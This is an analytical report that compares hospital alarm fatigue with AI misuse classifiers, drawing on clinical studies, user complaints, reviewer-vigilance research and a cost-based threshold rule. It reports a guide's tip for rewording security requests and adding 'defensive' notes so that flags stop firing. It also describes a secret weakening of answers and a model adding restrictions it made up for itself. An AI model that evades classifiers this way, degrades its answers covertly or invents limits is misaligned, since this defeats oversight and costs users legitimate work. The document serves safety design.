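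The second group's higher percentage could arise without any change in how people treated the actionable alarms. On average, the first group addressed about 12.4 of its 18 alarms and the second about 9.5 of its 11, so both groups could have answered all 8 actionable alarms and ignored about half of the rest. The experiment also could not detect emergencies missed because of the new settings, since the researchers removed only alarms they knew to be non-actionable, which a real hospital doesn't know in advance.

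### Removing drug alerts or ranking them by severity

Hospitals can switch off drug alerts one rule at a time, so the first step is to find the rules that produce the most useless alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software had classified as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the alerts.

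Switching off that rule would roughly halve the alerts, but taking the two drugs together can cause dangerous bleeding. The study traced false alerts to software that checked for interactions over too long a period and ignored details such as the patient's heart-rhythm measurements. Correcting those faults would remove false alerts with less risk of losing true ones.

A high override rate doesn't show that removing an alert is safe. Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, or about 2.5% of the reviewed overrides. In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, a sample of 382 alerts included 28 relevant ones, and doctors responded correctly to 13 of them. Switching off all 382 would have spared doctors 354 irrelevant alerts but also removed 13 that may have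 helped.

Ranking alerts by severity lets a hospital keep the minor ones while making them less prominent. In the best-known comparison, Paterno and colleagues (2009) studied drug-interaction alerts at two hospitals. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked its alerts, compared with 34% at the hospital that didn't.

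The difference is too large to dismiss, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways. An acceptance rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may have required clinicians to change the order before continuing. If so, the figure measures how well the software enforced a rule rather than how much attention clinicians paid. The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether each alert was right, or whether clinicians missed a dangerous interaction in a lower category.

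Making alerts less intrusive may not keep people responding. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020), Cha, Jung and colleagues studied a Seoul hospital whose software displayed coloured messages beneath a drug order without interrupting the doctor. Doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts over 18 months, towards the lower end of the 49% to 94% range found elsewhere. But overrides began to rise after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Cha and colleagues had no comparison group and did not judge which overrides were appropriate.

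People, rather than software, can rank the alarms. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives* describes an off-site centre where technicians watch patients' heart monitors and contact nurses or emergency teams about urgent problems. The clinic says results from the first 13 months suggest that hospitals can reduce unimportant alarms without increasing cardiac arrests. Such a system can keep sensitive limits because technicians without bedside duties screen the extra alarms, but it depends on those technicians staying alert.

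### Many alerts and many misses in the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model, software used in hundreds of US hospitals, scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes based on their records, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. It is more like a misuse classifier than an ordinary monitor is, because it combines many weak signs into one score.

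University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the first version of the tool on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so its precision was 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, for a recall of 33%. Of the patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about 1 for every 38 stays with an alert.

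Changing the threshold could not have solved both problems, because the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The area under its ROC curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model's predictions could count as correct even when doctors had already recognized the sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition but was not wrong.

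Epic released a second version in 2022. Three studies published in 2026 tested it:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.
- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 stays in three hospitals in the Boston area.
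- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, used 198,494 visits in another Massachusetts hospital system.

| Study | Version | Recall | Precision | Patients falsely flagged for each one correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan study, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% | 7 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 60% | 13–26% | 3–7 |
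| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 62% | 14.5% | 6 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 82% | 11% | 8 |

The second version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues chose thresholds that gave both versions a recall of 60%, and the older version's precision was then only 7% to 14%. The improvement therefore came from a better model rather than a different threshold. But the score needed to reach 60% recall ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

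The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available for the model to use. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught about 42% of all cases there.

Dutta and colleagues achieved the highest recall, but their threshold flagged about a fifth of all patients. The model's apparent precision also depended on how they defined sepsis. It was 11.4% under the definition used to train the model and 6.8% under one based on Medicare's quality rules, with thresholds chosen by the same method.

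These figures count each patient once, but staff may receive several alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the predictions hour by hour, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, instead of 6. Many hospitals therefore mute further alerts about a patient for a few hours. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave precision low.

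Muting can also hide correct alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the hour-by-hour ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alerts silenced later, correct ones. Their hospitals had not adapted the model to local patients, so the model might do better elsewhere. An AI company could similarly miss real misuse if it suppressed repeat flags on an account after a reviewer dismissed the first.

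### Whether fewer alarms led to better response

The evidence is mixed on whether reducing alarms helps, as it should if staff are overloaded. The hospital intervention mentioned earlier cut alarms by over 70% without improving response times. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tried new monitor settings and nurse training in one intensive care unit and judged that the two together did too little to relieve alarm fatigue.

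One possible reason is that most alarms can still be useless after a large reduction. Suppose a ward has 1,000 alarms a day, 10 of them actionable, and removes 700 of the other 990. Precision rises only from 1% to 3.3%, so nurses who have learned to distrust the alarms still have good reason to. Staff may also need time to notice that the alarms have improved, as we would expect if their distrust is learned.

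Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*, concluded that it was still unknown whether removing non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue or improves response. Researchers had only recently developed a validated questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue, and no study had yet used it to test an intervention. At Cincinnati Children's, staff compliance with the new alarm procedures rose from 38% to 95%, but compliance doesn't measure how well staff respond to emergencies.

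### Whether the studies could have detected missed emergencies

A study that reports no missed emergencies is reassuring only if it was large enough to find some. Suppose staff on a ward miss an emergency in 1 of every 1,000 patients, and wider alarm limits double the rate to 2 in 1,000. A study that follows 500 patients after the change has about a 37% chance of seeing no missed emergencies at all (0.998⁵⁰⁰). It would need about 23,500 patients before the change and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance.

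Researchers can get an earlier warning by counting a more common event that sometimes leads to the rare one. The oxygen trial detected a drawback of the lower limit because it counted episodes of low oxygen, which are far more common than deaths. Researchers counting only deaths could easily have concluded that the same change was safe.

The evidence that hospitals can greatly reduce alarms is strong, because many units have done it and some of the reductions are too large to be chance. A randomized trial supports the claim that fewer alarms come with more low oxygen, but only for one kind of alarm and one kind of patient. The evidence that whole packages of changes were safe comes mainly from before-and-after comparisons, and the evidence for severity ranking comes largely from a comparison of two hospitals.

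Hospitals can also discover a missed emergency more easily than AI companies can discover missed misuse. A patient whose alarm failed to sound is still in the building, and staff will usually find the problem eventually. Someone who gets harmful help from an AI model may use it months later, somewhere the company can't see. So if no harm is reported after a company relaxes its threshold, that is even weaker evidence of safety than it would be in a hospital.

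## How blocked users and safety reviewers respond

A doctor who thinks a drug alert is wrong can usually dismiss it in a few seconds and prescribe the drug anyway. When a misuse classifier wrongly blocks a request, the user can rarely override it and may not get an answer. Hospital studies of ignored alarms are therefore a better guide to how reviewers respond than to how blocked users do.

Honest users know why they wanted an answer, so they see every block as a mistake, however accurate the classifier is overall. Nurses, by contrast, can't tell from the sound of an alarm whether the patient is in danger. If people learn to distrust alarms that are usually wrong, as the laboratory experiments suggest, honest users should quickly learn to distrust blocks.

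A fallback to a weaker model is closer to an ordinary alert, because the user still gets an answer and can ignore the notice. Someone who sees the notice many times a day may stop reading it and lose track of which answers came from the weaker model.

Users who need more than the weaker answer can reword the request, give up, or move to another company's model. They can also apply for verified access or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers. Public sources contain examples of most of these responses but few figures on how often each occurs.

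### Complaints after the release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and users were complaining about false alarms by the next day. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected several complaints. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Anthropic's coding tool switched him to the older Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking "What is protein?" and getting the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally.

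In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, describes asking Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon, his program for analysing RNA sequencing data, in another programming language. Fable 5 flagged the request at once and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Earlier Opus models had helped him rewrite similar programs without much trouble. The block was probably a false alarm even under Anthropic's broad biology policy, because the request was about software engineering and only the program's purpose was biological.

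Security staff had similar complaints. Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai told SecurityWeek that terms common in defensive work, such as "impact analysis", often triggered the fallback. According to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, another researcher complained that even asking for a code review triggered it. But the same article quotes someone from an AI security start-up who preferred strict safeguards at release, which Anthropic could relax later.

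None of these complaints includes an error rate, and even a low rate could produce many complaints. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If Fable 5 had wrongly blocked only 1 in 10,000 of them, between 1,800 and 3,000 people would have had reason to complain. Khera said his company saw far more false alarms than the 5% false positive rate that he attributed to Anthropic. However, Anthropic's figure was the share of all users' sessions that were flagged. A security company would expect a much higher share, so Khera and Anthropic could both be right.

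Complaints are more useful for finding faults than for measuring them. If Famulare described the incident accurately, his request can't have caused the flag, because "hello!" contains nothing to classify. An engineer would then look for something else the classifier read or for a fault tied to his account. Anthropic told Claburn that it had made the safeguards too strict and was working on false positives in biology.

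Complaints continued after the safeguards improved. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that November's Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. On the same day, Turner (2026) warned readers in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* that they would probably hit a guardrail if they did real biology work. He had just used the model to build, in one attempt, a demonstration that encodes a sentence as DNA and reassembles it from fragments. His warning may well be right, since Anthropic still blocks much professional biology on purpose. But users who expect to be blocked may not try, and a developer's count of blocked requests doesn't include the ones users never sent.

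### Evaluators who counted the blocks

Independent testers ran into the same safeguards in June and, unlike most users, recorded how often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that several groups could not fully evaluate Fable 5:

- Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.
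- Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.
- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of them.

The blocks also made the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to the fallback model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Users of the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

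Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions: 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The lower score would have ranked it 94th instead of second. The difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Yet counting refusals as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average across many kinds of work can hide a restriction that makes the model nearly useless for one of them.

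These are block rates rather than false positive rates, because Anthropic intended some of the refusals. The tests also contain far more difficult science than ordinary use does.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8, as the fallback, did some or all of the work. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when it took the whole test. Users who accepted the fallback seem to have lost part of the newer model's advantage, but the blocked tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

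A safeguard can drive people away without flagging them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

### Wrongly flagged Codex users

OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex coding tool. A commenter in a forum thread posted by usefulposter said a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake. The commenter thought that OpenAI had since fixed the bug and that most people could keep using the model without doing anything, but didn't say how many users were affected.

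Retraining the classifier or raising its threshold may not fix a bug like this. Users can't tell a bug from a strict policy, because both produce the same message. Those who believed the flag was correct might have applied for verified access they didn't need.

False alarms continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide on a developer's blog, describes reports from February to April, including one from a user who was only reorganizing the interface of their own program. According to the guide, OpenAI sent flagged requests to the older GPT-5.2, and after repeated flags it could send all of an account's requests there.

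The guide recommends that users who would ask Codex to find vulnerabilities in a login system instead ask it to review the system for weaknesses so that they can fix them before release. They can also add a note to the project's files saying that all its security code is defensive. The guide has no data on how often this works, and if it does work, attackers can use the same wording. Rewording is also risky for honest users, because each failed attempt may add another flag, and enough flags could get the account restricted.

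Sometimes users can't tell that a safeguard is causing their problem. According to OpenAI's *Incident #4954* (2026), Codex users reported in June that their usage allowances were running out too quickly. About six hours after it began investigating, OpenAI traced some of these reports to its abuse and fraud systems, which were wrongly limiting certain accounts. The incident took three days to resolve. It shows that a company may miss some false flags if it looks only for complaints about them, though the systems involved were not cyber classifiers.

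### Switching to another model

In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he once did contract work for Anthropic, became convinced that Claude was sabotaging his machine-learning research. According to Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, he wrote a tool that sends his Claude work to one of two other models, Astra or Neon. Anthropic replied that it doesn't weaken Claude's answers about AI research at the time Claude gives them, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. It attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

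This case concerns AI research rather than biology or cybersecurity, and if Anthropic is right, no classifier was involved. It still clearly shows how easily a user can switch to another company's model. Once a user has automated the choice of model, the first company no longer receives the requests or any complaints about them.

The suspicion had a precedent in Fable 5's June release, which included a hidden restriction on requests about developing advanced AI. Fortune (2026) explained that users could receive deliberately weakened answers without knowing it, whereas the biology and cybersecurity safeguards displayed a notice. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but in response to strong protests, it replaced the restriction within days with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In November, users were still sharing screenshots of the June document, and some took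 them as evidence about the current model.

Even a rare restriction can badly damage trust if users can't see it. Someone who knows that a company has secretly weakened answers before has reason to suspect sabotage whenever the model makes an ordinary mistake. This is a different problem from alarm fatigue, and reducing the number of flags wouldn't solve it.

There is less evidence that blocked users move to models without safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that they could, citing a company in Prague that reproduced some of Anthropic's cybersecurity results using a much smaller, cheaper model with better supporting software. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders signed an open letter during the export controls in June calling for the return of Fable 5. They argued that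 the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, filled the gap. However, they were objecting to a ban on every user rather than to false flags, and their letter doesn't show what users did in response. Claburn also quotes the founder of a service that removes safeguards from models, who predicts that people won't put up with refusals in the long term and has a commercial interest in that outcome.

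A classifier can also look better than it is when wrongly flagged users leave. In the earlier example, a classifier produced about 5,000 false flags and 95 true ones a day. If the users responsible for half of the false flags left, precision would rise from 1.9% to 3.7% with no change in the classifier. To learn that the rise came from losing customers, the company would have to track what users do after their first false flag.

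### Applying for verified access

Verified access is the closest equivalent to a doctor's override, but users have to arrange it in advance. OpenAI's help article *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak* lists what its cybersecurity programme requires of individuals: a paid plan, stricter account security, a physical security key and an identity check. The programme isn't available in every region. Support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

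Approved users can still be blocked. OpenAI warns that they may see safety messages when a request looks high-risk or ambiguous. The programme has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and refuses less only under Red. OpenAI is working to reduce refusals under Blue too, but for now Blue users who want fewer refusals must choose a different model.

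The verification system can also fail. After correcting a technical fault, OpenAI revoked some Daybreak Blue users' access, apologized, and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. Losing access in the middle of a security job may be more disruptive than a single false flag, because all the blocks return at once.

### Experiments on how people react to refusals

Controlled studies can isolate the effect of a refusal on users. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people a series of requests and answers and collected 3,840 ratings. For each request, participants read a harmless or harmful motive and imagined it was their own. Each answer complied fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered a safer topic, or complied partially by giving general information without usable detail.

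Flat refusals got the worst ratings, including for willingness to use the system again. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. The user's assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should pay more attention to how a model refuses.

The result is hard to reconcile with the reaction to Fable 5's hidden restriction. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't state that the model is refusing. That is close to what made AI researchers so angry in June. One likely reason for the difference is that the participants didn't need the answers. They saw each reply only once, whereas a researcher who relies on a weakened answer may waste days before discovering the problem. Partial answers may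 work well if users are told that something has been left out, but the experiment didn't test this.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested the effect of refusal frequency, which matters more for alarm fatigue. Each of the 599 participants saw a system's replies to 18 general-knowledge questions and rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a short explanation.

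| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction with refusals, no explanation | Satisfaction with refusals, explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations made people dislike refusals less when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. Without an explanation, people disliked refusals equally at both frequencies, perhaps because the ratings were already close to the minimum. More refusals did not lower satisfaction with the answers the system gave.

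The explanations may have become less effective because people reread the same text, rather than because they saw more refusals. Nahar and colleagues used two explanations, one about insufficient information and one about conflicting information, so people who saw two refusals read each explanation once and people who saw four read each one twice. If repetition is the cause, a classifier's standard notice would lose its effect sooner, because a virologist might read it many times a day. Varying or tailoring the explanation might then help, although a detailed one could also show attackers what to change.

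Participants also preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they recognized that the wrong answers were less accurate. A company whose fallback model is weaker therefore can't assume that satisfied users are getting good answers. But the refusals in this study were for lack of knowledge, not safety, and the session took about 17 minutes. Neither experiment recorded whether people reworded their requests, gave up or left, the responses that matter most when choosing a threshold.

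### Evidence on reviewers from similar jobs

Safety reviewers, like hospital staff, must decide how much attention to give each flag, but they see no sign on the screen when they have dismissed a true one. The closest evidence comes from studies of security analysts, content moderators and people who search for rare objects. None of the studies below observed staff reviewing AI misuse flags, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference.

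For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts in security operations centres, who review alerts about possible attacks on an organization's network. Many of the alerts that the analysts called false positives were correct detections of something with a legitimate explanation, such as a colleague's authorized test. An analyst has to know the organization to dismiss these alerts safely. A reviewer at an AI company faces the same kind of flag when a penetration tester asks for an exploit, but usually can't ask the organization being tested whether it approved the test. The study is good evidence of what analysts find difficult, but it did not measure how many real attacks they missed.

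Content moderators also judge long queues of flagged material. Much of the research on them, including the review *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021), is about the distress caused by violent or abusive content. Reviewers of biology and cyber flags see more technical text and fewer disturbing images, so they may struggle more with recognizing what is dangerous.

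Experiments on visual search measure missed cases directly. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, people stopped searching sooner and were more willing to answer that no tool was there.

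Some of these misses are hasty keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

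*Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found a similar effect with emails, which are closer to conversations than pictures are. Volunteers detected a smaller share of malicious emails when these were rarer. Sawyer and Hancock point out that attackers could exploit this by attacking rarely. In the earlier example, about 2% of flags, or 95 a day, are true. If reviewers missed 30% of those, they would dismiss about 28 true flags a day. The real figure could be lower, because reviewers have more time per case than the volunteers did, or higher, because reviewers face people who are trying to look innocent.

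Rarity can also cause the opposite mistake. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. In another experiment, people rejected acceptable research proposals as unethical more often when clearly unethical ones became rare. A reviewer whose judgment shifted in this way would start banning legitimate users for requests that had previously seemed fine.

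Whether rarity leads to misses or to overreaction seems to depend on feedback. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report the rare colour, while people who received no feedback reported it too readily. Safety reviewers usually get partial feedback at best, because a banned user may appeal but a wrongdoer whose flag the reviewer dismissed will not report the mistake. It is therefore hard to predict whether a particular team will drift towards misses or overreaction, and a company that checks only bans or only dismissals could miss one kind of error.

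### Comparing the ward, the user and the reviewer

Misuse reviewers have to deal with attackers, whereas hospital staff rarely face anyone who wants an alarm to fail. An attacker can study which requests get through, imitate common false alarms, or fill the review queue with harmless requests that trigger flags. Hospital results may therefore understate the risk of overloading reviewers. A blocked user may also be an attacker, so making blocks easier for honest people to get around may help attackers too.

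| | Hospital ward | Blocked user | Safety reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the flag | A nurse or doctor | The software, then the user decides what to do next | The reviewer, often after an automated check |
| Can the person ignore it? | Usually | No, if it blocks the answer; the notice of a fallback, yes | Yes, by dismissing it |
| Does feedback arrive? | Often soon, from the patient's condition | The block is visible, but its exact cause often isn't | Seldom after a wrong dismissal; sometimes after a wrong ban, through an appeal |
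| How rare are true cases? | From under 1% to 36% of monitor alarms need action | None, for an honest user | About 2% of flags in the earlier example, more if an automated check removes false ones first |
| Is there an adversary? | No | The user may be one | Yes |
| Main danger of frequent false alarms | A late or absent response to an emergency | Lost work, workarounds and departures | Dismissing a real case or banning a legitimate user |

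## Choosing a threshold from costs, base rates and review capacity

Whoever sets a threshold is deciding, explicitly or not, how many legitimate requests to block to stop one harmful one. Medical researchers developed a simple rule from decision theory for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, and the same rule can make this choice explicit. It is hard to apply when missing one harmful request could be catastrophic, and it needs adjusting when a person has to act on the flag.

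### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking a legitimate request costs c, and letting a harmful one through causes a loss L. If the company blocks the request, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because the block is a mistake only if the request is legitimate. If it allows the request, its expected cost is p × L. Blocking is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

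block when p > c ÷ (c + L)

The right threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the company should block any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1%.

The medical version comes from Pauker and Kassirer's work, including *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *The threshold model revisited*, 2018). Replacing H with c and B with L gives the rule for blocking. The substitution assumes that a block prevents the whole loss, which is like assuming that a treatment always works.

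Many classifiers rank requests well but don't produce true probabilities. Their developers can apply the same rule to the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until the curve's slope, the extra recall gained for each extra point of false positive rate, falls to:

slope = (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate × c ÷ L

*The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) discusses this kind of choice. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a fuller formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. In one of its examples, a strict threshold for reading mammograms detects 80% of cancers and gives false alarms for 20% of healthy women, while a more lenient one detects 95% but gives false alarms for 50%.

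Which threshold is better depends on how common cancer is. If 100 women in 10,000 have it, the lenient threshold finds 15 more cancers and causes 2,970 more false alarms, or 198 for each extra cancer. It is the better choice only if missing a cancer is more than 198 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the women had cancer, the lenient threshold would cause only 2 more false alarms for each extra cancer it found. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out that choosing any threshold requires information about base rates as well as values.

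Swets and colleagues say that thresholds in practice usually correspond to slopes between about 1/5 and 5. In the earlier example, where 1 in 100,000 of the 10 million daily requests is harmful, a slope of 5 would be right only if a miss were about 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Comparing classifiers by net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin used the same reasoning to compare diagnostic tests. Their measure, net benefit, counts the correct flags and subtracts the false ones, after converting false flags into the same unit:

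net benefit = recall × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × c ÷ L

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this to an importer's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as spending and c ÷ L as the exchange rate. For example, a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

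The table shows each classifier's net benefit for the example service, multiplied by 10 million to give a daily total. A net benefit of 90 is as good as catching 90 harmful requests with no false alarms. Both classifiers have a recall of 95%.

| A miss is as bad as | No classifier | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 0.38% | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 0 | −405 | −3,705 | −999,890 |
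| 1,000 false alarms | 0 | 90 | 57 | −9,900 |
| 1,000,000 false alarms | 0 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the company is better off without a classifier. The more accurate classifier becomes worthwhile when a miss is about 53 times as bad, and the less accurate one when a miss is about 400 times as bad. If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the difference between the two classifiers almost disappears, and even blocking everything looks reasonable.

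### When a miss could be catastrophic

With c = 1 and L = 1,000,000, the company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. In the example service, the average request's chance of being harmful is ten times that threshold even before classification, so the company could answer hardly any questions about pathogens or network security. If L were a billion, the threshold would be about one in a billion. The policy would therefore depend almost entirely on L, which nobody can measure.

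A good classifier reduces the problem. If its recall is 95%, it misses 5 harmful requests among the nearly 10 million it doesn't flag, so an unflagged request has about a 1 in 2 million chance of being harmful, which is low enough to allow. But if recall against real attackers is below about 90%, that chance is above the threshold even for unflagged requests, and the rule again leads to blocking everything.

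Anthropic used similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It blocked much less in other subjects. Nothing in the rule limits it to biology, so anyone who accepts the reasoning has to explain why c and L are less extreme than they first appear.

One answer is to count only uplift, which is the help a wrongdoer could not have got elsewhere. If other tools would have provided 90% of the help, the model is responsible for only about a tenth of the loss. This argument is strong when weaker models can do the same task, as Anthropic said was true of the vulnerabilities that led to the June export controls. It is less convincing for Fable 5's biology, because Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

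Estimates of uplift can easily count the same thing twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this in medicine, where a doctor may include an outcome in both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving the disease untreated. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 comes from a wrongdoer, and 1 wrongdoer in 1,000 would succeed. Setting p at one in a million already accounts for the wrongdoers who would fail, so dividing L by 1,000 as well would understate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

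False alarms may also do more harm than annoying a user. If a defender can't get help finding a flaw, an attacker may use it first, and OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 wrongly blocked requests would have prevented a loss of 50,000. That adds 5 to the average cost of a false alarm, raising it from 1 to 6. But the same standard of uplift has to apply to defenders. If the fallback model or another company's product would have done the job, the block only delayed the defender.

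A block is also worth less if the wrongdoer gets the answer some other way. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that is meant to prevent heart attacks but has a 1% risk of an equally serious side effect. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, it is worth taking when the risk without it exceeds 5%, but if it cuts the risk by only a tenth, that threshold doubles to 10%. Similarly, if half of all blocked wrongdoers succeed by retrying, a block prevents only half the loss.

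The table combines these adjustments, using assumed numbers.

| Adjustment | c | L | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 |
| Other tools would give 90% of the help | 1 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 |
| Blocked defenders would have prevented some harm | 6 | 100,000 | about 1 in 16,700 |
| Half of blocked wrongdoers succeed anyway | 6 | 50,000 | about 1 in 8,300 |

Together they raise the threshold by a factor of about 120. An average request in the example service is now well below it, so the company no longer has to block everything.

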